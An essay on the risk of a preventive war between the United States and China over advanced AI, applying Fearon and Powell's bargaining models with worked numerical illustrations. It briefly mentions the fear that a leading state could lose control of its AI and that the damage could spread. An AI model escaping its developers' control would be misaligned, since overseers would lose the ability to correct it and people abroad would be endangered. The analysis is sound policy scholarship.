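# Can confidence-building, restraint and shared intelligence reduce the risk of preventive war over advanced AI?

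## The fear of a rival's AI breakthrough

A preventive war over advanced AI is a war that one state starts because it expects another to gain overwhelming power from AI and would rather fight before that happens. No such war has taken place. Researchers who take the possibility seriously are mainly concerned with the United States, home of the leading AI companies, and China, whose companies are some months behind. These researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

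Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Many writers call this "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), while Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "powerful AI". Superintelligence, which remains a theoretical possibility, is advanced AI that far exceeds humans, perhaps by as much as humans exceed frogs or fieldmice (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). On AGI, 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened quickly since then. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

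### How a small lead could grow

AI systems already do much of the programming that AI companies need to build the next AI systems. The feared breakthrough could begin if they came to do all of the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running and designing their own successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rendall and colleagues add that the feedback loop may extend beyond software, since AI could also help design better chips and manufacture more of them.

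Under such a loop, a lead of a few months would matter much more than it does today. If two countries are seven months apart when the first reaches the tenfold speed-up, the first will have done seven months of research at ten times the old pace by the time the second catches up to that point. That is almost six years of progress at today's pace. Even if the second country then moved just as fast, it would still face systems years better than its own by present standards. This holds only if the speed-up lasts and nothing leaks. Some analysts think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived, and others point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production.

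Next, the leader turns better AI into power over other states. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of this power. At the lower level, a state could subdue its adversaries without disabling their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, the deterrent fails, because AI has found the submarines and mobile launchers that were supposed to survive an attack, or because a missile defence stops the surviving missiles. The higher level amounts to what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, power so great and lasting that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on every rival. Scholars disagree about whether AI could ever deliver this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals have countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

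In the last step, the rival's leaders come to expect that their missiles, hackers and spies, which work today, will not work in a few years. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for what those leaders fear most, that the United States would use its advantage to end their country's existence as an independent state. American promises would not remove this fear, because a state with overwhelming power can break its promises with few consequences. Theorists of war call this the commitment problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give a second motive, the fear that the leading state might lose control of its own AI and that the damage would spread beyond its borders. A government could then see reason to interfere with an AI project even if it believed the people running it had good intentions.

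### Four kinds of attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered a preventive strike to cripple China's nuclear programme. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to attack. Sabotage damages a programme covertly, or at least short of open war, as the Stuxnet computer worm did at Iran's nuclear facilities. A nuclear first strike begins a conflict with nuclear weapons, typically by attacking the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them.

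These categories overlap, because "preventive" and "preemptive" describe the reason for an attack while "sabotage" and "first strike" describe the means. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, which would have been a preventive attack by nuclear means. An attack on an AI project could range from a cyberattack that quietly degrades a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to missile strikes on data centres. Writers on AI do not always distinguish "preventive" from "preemptive". *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an American AI compound in the desert would be open to "preemptive attack", but the attack it describes is preventive because it is meant to head off a future imbalance.

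The attacker's motive affects what could calm it. If it fears an imminent strike, good information can show that the rival's troops, aircraft and missiles are not moving. Fear that the rival will gain a decisive advantage is harder to ease this way, because it rests on a forecast rather than on the current state of the rival's forces.

### Why belief matters more than feasibility

Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe, so the danger can arise before anyone proves that a decisive advantage is possible. Patell and Guest base their argument on this point. They doubt that the United States could obtain such an advantage, but they think the risk of preventive action would rise if foreign governments perceived American AI as a severe enough threat.

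Governments can easily misjudge each other's AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues observe that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI systems' abilities are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They can also be wrong about whose project they are looking at. After the London company DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest cite this to show that rivals may see close ties between AI companies and Washington whether or not such ties exist.

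American politicians have given foreign analysts plenty of reason to think the United States wants to win a race for advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both, but see no sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

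Policymakers' beliefs can also make war less likely. Those with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and people do not go to war over a threat they dismiss. This protection could disappear quickly if AI systems visibly began to improve themselves.

### The pace of AI and the gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154. For comparison, GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5, are roughly eight points apart. In a more concrete test of current systems, the British and American governments jointly simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network in the summer of 2026. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Four publicly available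 models had by then completed the whole attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Evidence on how far AI research is already automated comes largely from AI companies. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their own models are speeding up their research and development. Speeding up human researchers is still well short of the fully autonomous research in the scenario above. Companies also have commercial reasons to talk up their products, but a foreign intelligence service cannot easily discount their claims.

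Chinese models trail American ones, and most estimates put the distance at between four and nine months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, by Epoch's index, every model at the frontier was American and Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range from four months to fourteen. The direction since then is harder to establish:

- The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) four to seven months behind in mid-2026, against six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.
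- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government agency, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, about eight months behind, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder points out that an independent index showed the gap holding roughly steady.
- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in autumn 2026 at only 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.
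- By late November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of tests, and the best American model 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that tighter American controls on chips, and on the copying of American models, could stretch the gap to nine months.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. The 3 per cent figure matches the gap between two scores on a single benchmark, 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for one of Anthropic's. When strong models all score near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can represent months of progress. Harder tests separate them more clearly. In the joint government evaluation, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on a set of software-exploitation tasks, while China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent.

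Estimates of the gap also differ because they cover different subjects and models. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in that one field. Tom's Hardware repeats Barry's figure as though it described intelligence in general. Rankings also change within weeks. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), which quotes the scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". All these figures describe models that a company has released or given to testers, but a government worried about self-improving AI would care most about systems still inside the laboratory.

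Officials can therefore find a figure to support almost any view they already hold. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported the 3 per cent figure as the lowest on record. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American models have stayed months ahead on general benchmarks, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win, often citing its engineers, electricity or data. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

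If AI keeps improving at about its present rate, a short lead should reassure the country that is behind. That country can expect to have comparable systems within a year, and six months is little time to design, build and deploy weapons that would overturn a nuclear balance. A lead of several years is more dangerous because the leader might go through the whole period of automated research before its rival starts. But if research becomes fully automated, even seven months may be long enough for a sudden shift, as the arithmetic above shows.

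A short lead also discourages the leader from slowing down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow only by as much as they are ahead, so he wants the lead kept as large as possible. Export controls on chips and barriers against copying are ways to enlarge it, but they also make a decisive American advantage look more likely to Beijing. A policy meant to allow more time for safety could therefore strengthen the motive for a preventive attack.

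### The measures proposed

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, visits and hotlines, make peaceful conduct easier to recognise without limiting what either side builds. One example would be the alert system for AI incidents that the United States proposed to China in September 2026, described in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Better intelligence, whether gathered by a state or shared by its rival, would show how far a project has advanced, which can dispel exaggerated fears but also confirm justified ones. Verified limits on development would commit states not to build the most dangerous systems, or to build them more slowly, and would let each side check the other's compliance. Restraint in use would allow the leading state to build such systems but commit it never to use them to threaten another state's survival.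 The difficulty is convincing a frightened rival to believe that commitment.

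## Why a coming loss of power can cause war without any misunderstanding

Governments sometimes go to war because they misjudge a rival's strength or plans, but they can also go to war after judging both correctly. The theory that explains this starts from a question in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which is why the two sides don't settle before fighting. Both know that war will destroy lives and wealth, and they could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce.

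He illustrates the puzzle with two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose one state would win a war with probability p, and war would cost it c₁ and the other state c₂, measured as fractions of the value of whatever they are disputing. Both are better off than at war if the first state gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The more a war would cost, the wider this range.

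Fearon assumes that leaders do not like gambling with their country's survival and that states can divide what they are disputing. He accepts that some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but thinks a side payment could usually settle the matter. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even for an indivisible prize, two states could draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and both would expect to do better than by fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore sees two broad explanations of war between rational states: they lack information about each other, or they cannot commit to a bargain.

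### Fears that information can correct

An information problem is a cause of war that would vanish if each side knew the other's capabilities and intentions. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split can give both that much. Two rational governments with the same evidence should agree on who would win, so Fearon traces such disagreements to facts that one side knows and the other does not.

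Sharing those facts is hard because each side can gain by misrepresenting them. Before the war of 1904–05, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its army was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. In a formal model of such bargaining, Fearon finds that letting a state declare its willingness to fight does not change the risk of war when the state risks nothing by doing so. A state may have to accept some loss or danger before its rival believes it.

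### Fears that information can confirm

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem, which remains even when both states have full information. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Both states would prefer a guarantee that the rising state will not exploit its future strength, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know this guarantee would be worthless once that state became dominant.

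Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it. He does not claim that this fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and their fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it would not.

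Learning more about a rival can even make war more likely. In the 1930s British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. In Powell's account, this uncertainty helped delay the war, which came after British leaders had grown confident that Hitler wanted more than they would concede.

The same could happen with AI. If Chinese leaders correctly suspected that an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, an inspection could confirm their suspicion and remove their last reason to wait. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's two causes to superintelligence, treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. Patell and Guest use the same distinction to judge American promises of restraint. Convincing rivals that the United States meant well would be enough if the problem were only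 one of information. But if a future American government would be tempted to break its word, the United States would also have to change its own incentives or give up the ability to do what its rivals fear.

### Why the shift must be large and fast

States rise and decline all the time, usually without war. Powell showed how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. To keep the peace, the rising state must offer its declining rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting today. It can hand over everything in dispute now and promise more later, but nobody will believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could by then take by force. If everything it can give now, plus everything it can believably promise, is worth less to the declining state than war, the declining state attacks.

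Powell measures a state's power by what it could secure for itself by fighting. War follows if the rising state's power in this sense grows from one period to the next by more than the two states would save by staying at peace. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the disputed good that a war would destroy. An increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of the good, but no increase is enough if war would destroy half of it or more.

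The same mechanism can produce preemptive attacks. When striking first gives a great advantage, a state that waits passes that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

### An illustration

This example uses Fearon's structure with invented numbers. Two states dispute a good that yields 1 in every period. Each values a period at 95 per cent of the one before it, so the whole stream is worth 20. If they fight, the winner keeps the good for ever. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but only a 0.1 chance from the next period onwards. War reduces its payoff by c.

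War now is worth 10 − c to the declining state, which is half of 20 less the cost. To work out what peace is worth, start with the present period. The most the rising state can concede is the whole of that period's good, which is 1. From the next period the rising state makes the demands, and it need leave its rival no more than the rival could get by fighting. That is a tenth of 20 less the cost, or 2 − c. If c is greater than 2, fighting would be worth less than nothing and the rising state need leave nothing at all. Peace is therefore worth at most

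1 + 0.95 × max(0, 2 − c).

The declining state attacks whenever c is below 9. Even a war that cost it 8, or 40 per cent of everything at stake, would be worth 2, against 1 for peace. Neither state has misunderstood anything. Both know the odds, and both know that a war will waste a large part of the good. (Fearon's published formula leaves out the floor at zero. With these numbers it would have the state attack at any cost below 142, seven times the value of the good.)

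The figure of 9 depends on how the two states divide what they save by not fighting after the shift. Fearon assumes that the rising state keeps all of it. Powell considers the most that the rising state could credibly give away. If war costs each state c, the rising state could expect 18 − c from fighting after the shift, so it could leave its rival as much as 2 + c without preferring war. In that case, the declining state would attack only if c were below about 3.6. Fearon's assumption is closer to what a government would fear from a rival with overwhelming power.

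The speed of the shift matters a great deal in Powell's version. If the chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal steps instead of one, bargaining would be certain to fail only when war cost less than about 0.2. The two states can adjust their bargain after each step, so the rising state never has to make a promise that it will soon have good reason to break. A slow change in the balance of AI capabilities would leave time for these adjustments, but a sudden jump from automated research might not.

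### When the shift is uncertain

No government can be sure that advanced AI will give its rival overwhelming power, so let q be the probability that this shift happens. If it does not happen, the declining state keeps half the good, a share worth 10. If it does happen, and the cost of war c is between 2 and 9, peace is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth 10 − 9q on average, and attacking is still worth 10 − c. The state attacks when q is greater than c/9.

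A state's threshold belief is the probability of a ruinous power shift above which it prefers attacking now to waiting. If the state loses 5 for certain by attacking (c = 5) and risks losing 9 by waiting, the threshold is 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

Suppose the rising state could be trusted to show some restraint, so that peace after the shift was worth 4 to its rival instead of 1. With c still at 5, the threshold would rise to 5/6, or 83 per cent. The table gives the threshold for three costs of war.

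| Cost of war to the attacker (c) | Threshold if peace after the shift is worth 1 | Threshold if it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 7 | 78% | Never attacks |

Better information can prevent or provoke an attack, depending on whether the true risk is below or above the level at which a government would attack. Suppose a government would attack if it put the chance of a ruinous shift in power above 56 per cent. Accurate information would prevent an attack if the government believed the chance was 70 per cent when the evidence supported only 30, and would provoke one if those two figures were reversed.

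In Patell and Guest's argument, a rival must believe three things for its fear to pass the threshold: that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to end the rival's independence. A government that thought each of these 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at 34 per cent. That is well short of 56 per cent, which would require more than 82 per cent confidence at each step. But 34 per cent would be just enough to justify an attack that cost only 3, so a government that expects an attack to cost it little needs much less evidence.

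### Three ways to reduce the incentive

In the illustration, a state attacks when q is greater than c/(10 − v), where v is the value of peace to that state after the shift. Outsiders can try to change q, v, or what the attacker would get from a war.

Information lowers q, the rival's belief that a ruinous shift is coming, only where that belief is too high. If the belief is accurate, the rising state has to make the shift itself less likely and show that it has done so. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own new strength, because doing so may avoid a war. European powers in earlier centuries sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make matching gains after one of them acquired territory. Limits on AI development would follow the same logic.

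Raising v means making life after the shift more bearable for the rival, which would need far less than an equal share of the good. Keeping about 16 per cent after the shift would make peace worth 4. Keeping about 21 per cent would make it worth 5, and a state facing a war cost of 5 would then have no reason to attack, even if the shift were certain. The commitment problem returns here because the rival has to believe that it will be left alone. Patell and Guest use models of costly signalling to ask when such a promise could be credible.

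The shift might also be temporary. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint has to last only until then. Suppose that in the illustration the declining state lost everything for ten periods and then recovered its half. Peace would still be worth about 6.7 to it, so it would not attack at a cost of 5. The prospect of recovery would not reassure a government that does not expect to survive the ten periods.

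A declining state may also be able to protect its future bargaining power. Fearon observes that if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. Nuclear weapons can partly provide this commitment. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can keep bidding after it has fallen far behind in other ways. He doubts that AI would change this, so he thinks the danger of a sudden loss of power is too small to justify a preemptive attack.

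The remaining approach is to make an attack less rewarding. Raising the attacker's losses from war from 5 to 7 lifts the threshold from 56 to 78 per cent. Cutting its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4 has the same effect, because either change lowers the value of war by 2. If its losses would be 9 or more, the state never attacks, however certain it is that the shift will come. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence, divides the ways of averting an attack on an AI project into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection reduces the rival's chance of success, and retaliation increases its losses. Reassurance, in which he includes transparency and sharing technology, changes the rival's beliefs and its prospects under peace.

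These approaches can partly replace one another. A promise of restraint that a rival only half believes may be enough if an attack would also be expensive and likely to fail. The same promise would do much less against a rival that thought it could sabotage a data centre without being identified.

### What the model leaves out

In the illustration, a victorious attacker keeps the good for ever. An attack on an AI project would be more likely to delay it, because the other country would still have its engineers and could rebuild. Suppose an attack was sure to succeed but postponed the shift by only five periods. The attacker would keep its half of the good for that time and then face the same loss as before. The delay would be worth about 2 to the attacker, so it would attack only if the cost were below about 2, rather than 9. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise the related but broader objection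 that the theory explains why the declining state starts a war, but not how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other.

The model also includes only two states. If several governments feared the same AI project, each might wait for another to attack it and bear the losses. A government might also decide not to attack because a third country would gain while the two rivals fought, or could make the same breakthrough a few years later.

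In the model, the shift in power happens automatically, whereas real governments decide whether to pursue it. Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro have modelled rising states that choose whether to arm and may try to do so in secret. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which real states are not. Powell shows that leaders who expect a victory to keep them in office may choose war even when their country as a whole would do better with a settlement.

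*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The thresholds above show when an attack would tempt a calculating government, but they don't predict how often attacks would happen.

Leaders also misjudge their chances. Fearon sets such errors aside, but small ones make a large difference in the illustration. If a leader faces war losses of 5 and believes the odds of winning are 70 per cent when they are really 50, war seems to be worth 9 instead of 5. If peace without the shift would still be worth 10, attacking then seems worthwhile once the chance of the shift exceeds 11 per cent, rather than 56 per cent. A leader who put the same odds of winning at 30 per cent would see nothing to gain from attacking even if the shift were certain.

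## What leaders would have to believe before attacking

A government that attacked a rival's AI project to head off a breakthrough would be acting on six beliefs:

1. The rival is close to the breakthrough.
2. The breakthrough would give the rival decisive power, even over a state with a secure second strike (nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage).
3. That power would last.
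4. The rival would abuse it.
5. An attack would stop the rival, or delay it for long enough to matter.
6. The cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war, is worth bearing.

Beliefs 1 to 4 determine how likely the government thinks a ruinous shift in power is. Beliefs 5 and 6 help determine its threshold belief.

### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out to judge how tempting such an attack would be. They leave aside whether AGI is technically feasible and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards it continued. The research organisation RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that they think matter most:

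- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- how much each of these would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

With AI, the expected shift in power depends largely on how fast new systems spread through the economy and the armed forces. If that takes many years, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. If AI begins to improve itself and changes the military balance very quickly, waiting looks far more dangerous. An attack is more likely to work if the rival's project is concentrated, since a few enormous data centres are easier to destroy than many scattered and hardened ones. How much the attacker would lose depends mainly on whether it could avoid a general war, which might cause the destruction it feared.

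Burdette and Demelash think leaders are most likely to attack if they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. It is lowest when leaders expect AI to spread slowly, doubt that force would work, or think they could tolerate a stronger rival. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

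The finding about monopolies is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know that the breakthrough was possible and have some idea of its military value. It might also expect its new capabilities to weaken any retaliation. A state without AGI would have to guess at all of this, and its opponent might already be stronger. If the finding is right, an American promise never to use AI to end China's independence would not cover the more likely kind of attack unless it also ruled out strikes on Chinese laboratories that were catching up.

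Other writers rate the danger higher. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage may turn to preventive action. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. An American government would race to superintelligence only if it assumed that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On those same assumptions, a rival would have good reason to fight before the United States built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AGI.

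These arguments are conditional, and Burdette and Demelash could accept most of them. They too think leaders might attack if they believed in a decisive and irreversible shift. The disagreement is mostly about how many of the six beliefs real leaders will come to hold, and how firmly.

### Knowing that a breakthrough is near

A state's growing power most often provokes a preventive response when it is about to cross an important military threshold. The clearest example is a first nuclear weapon, and AI may have no equivalent. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, warns in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight, leaving governments unable to tell which phase of the competition they are in. A RAND researcher doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a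 rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

Satellites can help a government estimate how much computing power a rival's data centres hold. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites reveal much less about which algorithms are running there or what the resulting models can do. Governments will know even less about rivals' models if companies keep their best ones in-house for longer, though a well-placed spy could supply much of the missing information.

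Uncertainty about timing can restrain a government, because few leaders would risk a war over a breakthrough that might be ten years away. But it can also push a government to act sooner if it believes the breakthrough will come without warning, because waiting for proof would then mean waiting too long. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the collection that includes Fearon's essay on nuclear weapons, considers whether this period of uncertainty is more dangerous than the race itself. Sarah Kreps's chapter, "Racing toward clarity", examines how faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If it did, that would weaken the case for slowing AI down to prevent a war.

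### Decisive power against nuclear weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues about as strongly as anyone that superintelligence would give a country decisive power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he says that a country can use other strengths to make up for falling behind in technologies such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not in superintelligence. He compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb.

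The political scientist Weisiger (2025) disputes this in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, beginning with nuclear weapons. He argues that they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single one getting through could do intolerable damage. As long as all of this is true, he finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike.

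A hypothetical example shows how demanding such a strike would be. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 63 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still nearly 10 per cent. Real failures would probably come in clusters, because a single mistake about how a submarine hides could spare every missile on board. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy.

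Believers in a decisive advantage reply that superintelligence could change the conditions Weisiger relies on. Nobody can rule this out for a technology that does not exist. But to disarm its rival safely, the leading state needs to be almost sure that every part of its plan will work, while the rival only has to leave the leading state in some doubt. The rival could also respond to new methods of detection by building more launchers, moving them more often or adding decoys, all of which would be far less expensive than a war.

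Nuclear weapons therefore give a frightened government a strong reason not to start a preventive war over AI, but they protect less well against panic in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to fire, even if the fear were unjustified. They also worry that governments might hand launch decisions to machines, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they will not do this, but a weaker state that was losing ground might find it attractive.

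A country that leads in AI might still hope to win a conventional war quickly. Weisiger doubts this too, because a player can limit a smarter opponent's advantage by being unpredictable. Someone who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors will win about a third of the rounds against any opponent. Weisiger adds that famous victories of cunning were usually gambles. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on misleading the defenders about where the main attack would come, and the German army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. AI might find the best available gamble, but the attack could still fail.

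Weisiger thinks AI would be most likely to outclass humans in cyberwar. Even there, an attacker has no reliable way to reach systems physically disconnected from outside networks. Russia has had every reason to use its whole cyber arsenal against Ukraine, but it has not managed to shut down Ukrainian society generally. On the battlefield, firepower is now so great that armies must spread out and hide, which makes breakthroughs hard however clever the plan. Opponents also adapt to new weapons. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming and simple nets. A military that relied on AI would still keep losing equipment and have to replace it, so factory output would limit how much its intelligence could help.

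Weisiger's evidence comes mostly from wars between opponents with broadly similar technology. He accepts that armies unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent, citing the Iraq War of 2003. If AI research sped up so much that one great power fell years behind another, its position might be more like Iraq's than Ukraine's. Its conventional forces would then give it little protection, and its security would depend almost entirely on its nuclear weapons. These would still protect China or Russia a great deal, but a state without them would have little protection.

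Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically give a state power. The state would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and he expects that this will sometimes prove unworkable. Some of the mechanisms he describes, such as economic growth and new military capabilities, would help the leading state, but another, large-scale loss of control over AI, could hurt it.

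### A lasting advantage, and an abusive rival

Bargaining models of how new weapons spread between states predict war when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. A lead of a few months is hardly durable, because the country behind could expect to catch up.

A short lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to hold everyone else back, for example by wrecking their data centres. That would be an abuse of power, so beliefs 3 and 4 are hard to separate. A Chinese leader who expected the United States to attack any laboratory that came close to catching up would have reason to think both that the American lead would last and that Washington would exploit it. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests that this expectation would not be absurd.

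Military superiority does not guarantee political control. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the kind of government it wanted in either. He thinks AI propaganda would not persuade people to act against their core interests, and that a population that suspected every message of being enemy propaganda might resist harder. This is good evidence that occupying a large country would remain difficult, but it may not reassure that country's leaders. An attacker could remove their government without being able to build a new one, and leaders who fear for their own survival care little how the occupation turns out.

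A government could also fear a rival that had no hostile intentions, because the rival might fail to control its AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers want would remove only one of several independent risks of catastrophe. Fear of an accident could replace fear of abuse as a reason to attack, and promises of good behaviour would not relieve it.

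### Whether an attack would work, and what it would cost

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack on a handful of sites might be feasible, but it would leave the rival with other data centres and with people who know how to rebuild. In the previous section's illustration, an attack that merely delayed the shift was worth making only if the attacker's losses were very small.

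History suggests that a belief in quick success strongly affects whether leaders attack. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee examines twelve shifts of power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. In the large majority of cases, the outcome fits the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims to win quickly by throwing the enemy off balance. The shift passed peacefully if the state had only an attrition strategy, which aims to grind the enemy down. Twelve cases are not many, and none involved two nuclear powers. Still, the pattern suggests that concentrating an AI project in a few places is dangerous partly because a rival's generals could then imagine a short war.

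The consequences for the attacker depend mostly on how the victim would respond. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and also believed that they could use force without starting a general war. Those two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a rival hostile enough to destroy a country later is unlikely to accept the bombing of its most valuable laboratories now. A government would have to believe that its ruthless enemy would still hold back after being attacked, or that it could hide its own responsibility for the attack.

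### How the doubts add up

A government that was 70 per cent sure of each of beliefs 1 to 4, given the ones before it, would put the chance of a ruinous shift at only 24 per cent. The table below, again using invented numbers, shows how this affects its willingness to risk war. Losing everything the government values, whether through the shift or a general war, counts as a loss of 100. An attack counts as a loss of 2 and has an even chance of stopping the rival if it does not start a general war.

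| Confidence in each of beliefs 1 to 4 | Chance of a ruinous shift | Highest risk of general war the government would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% |
| 90% | 66% | 47% |
| 95% | 81% | 68% |

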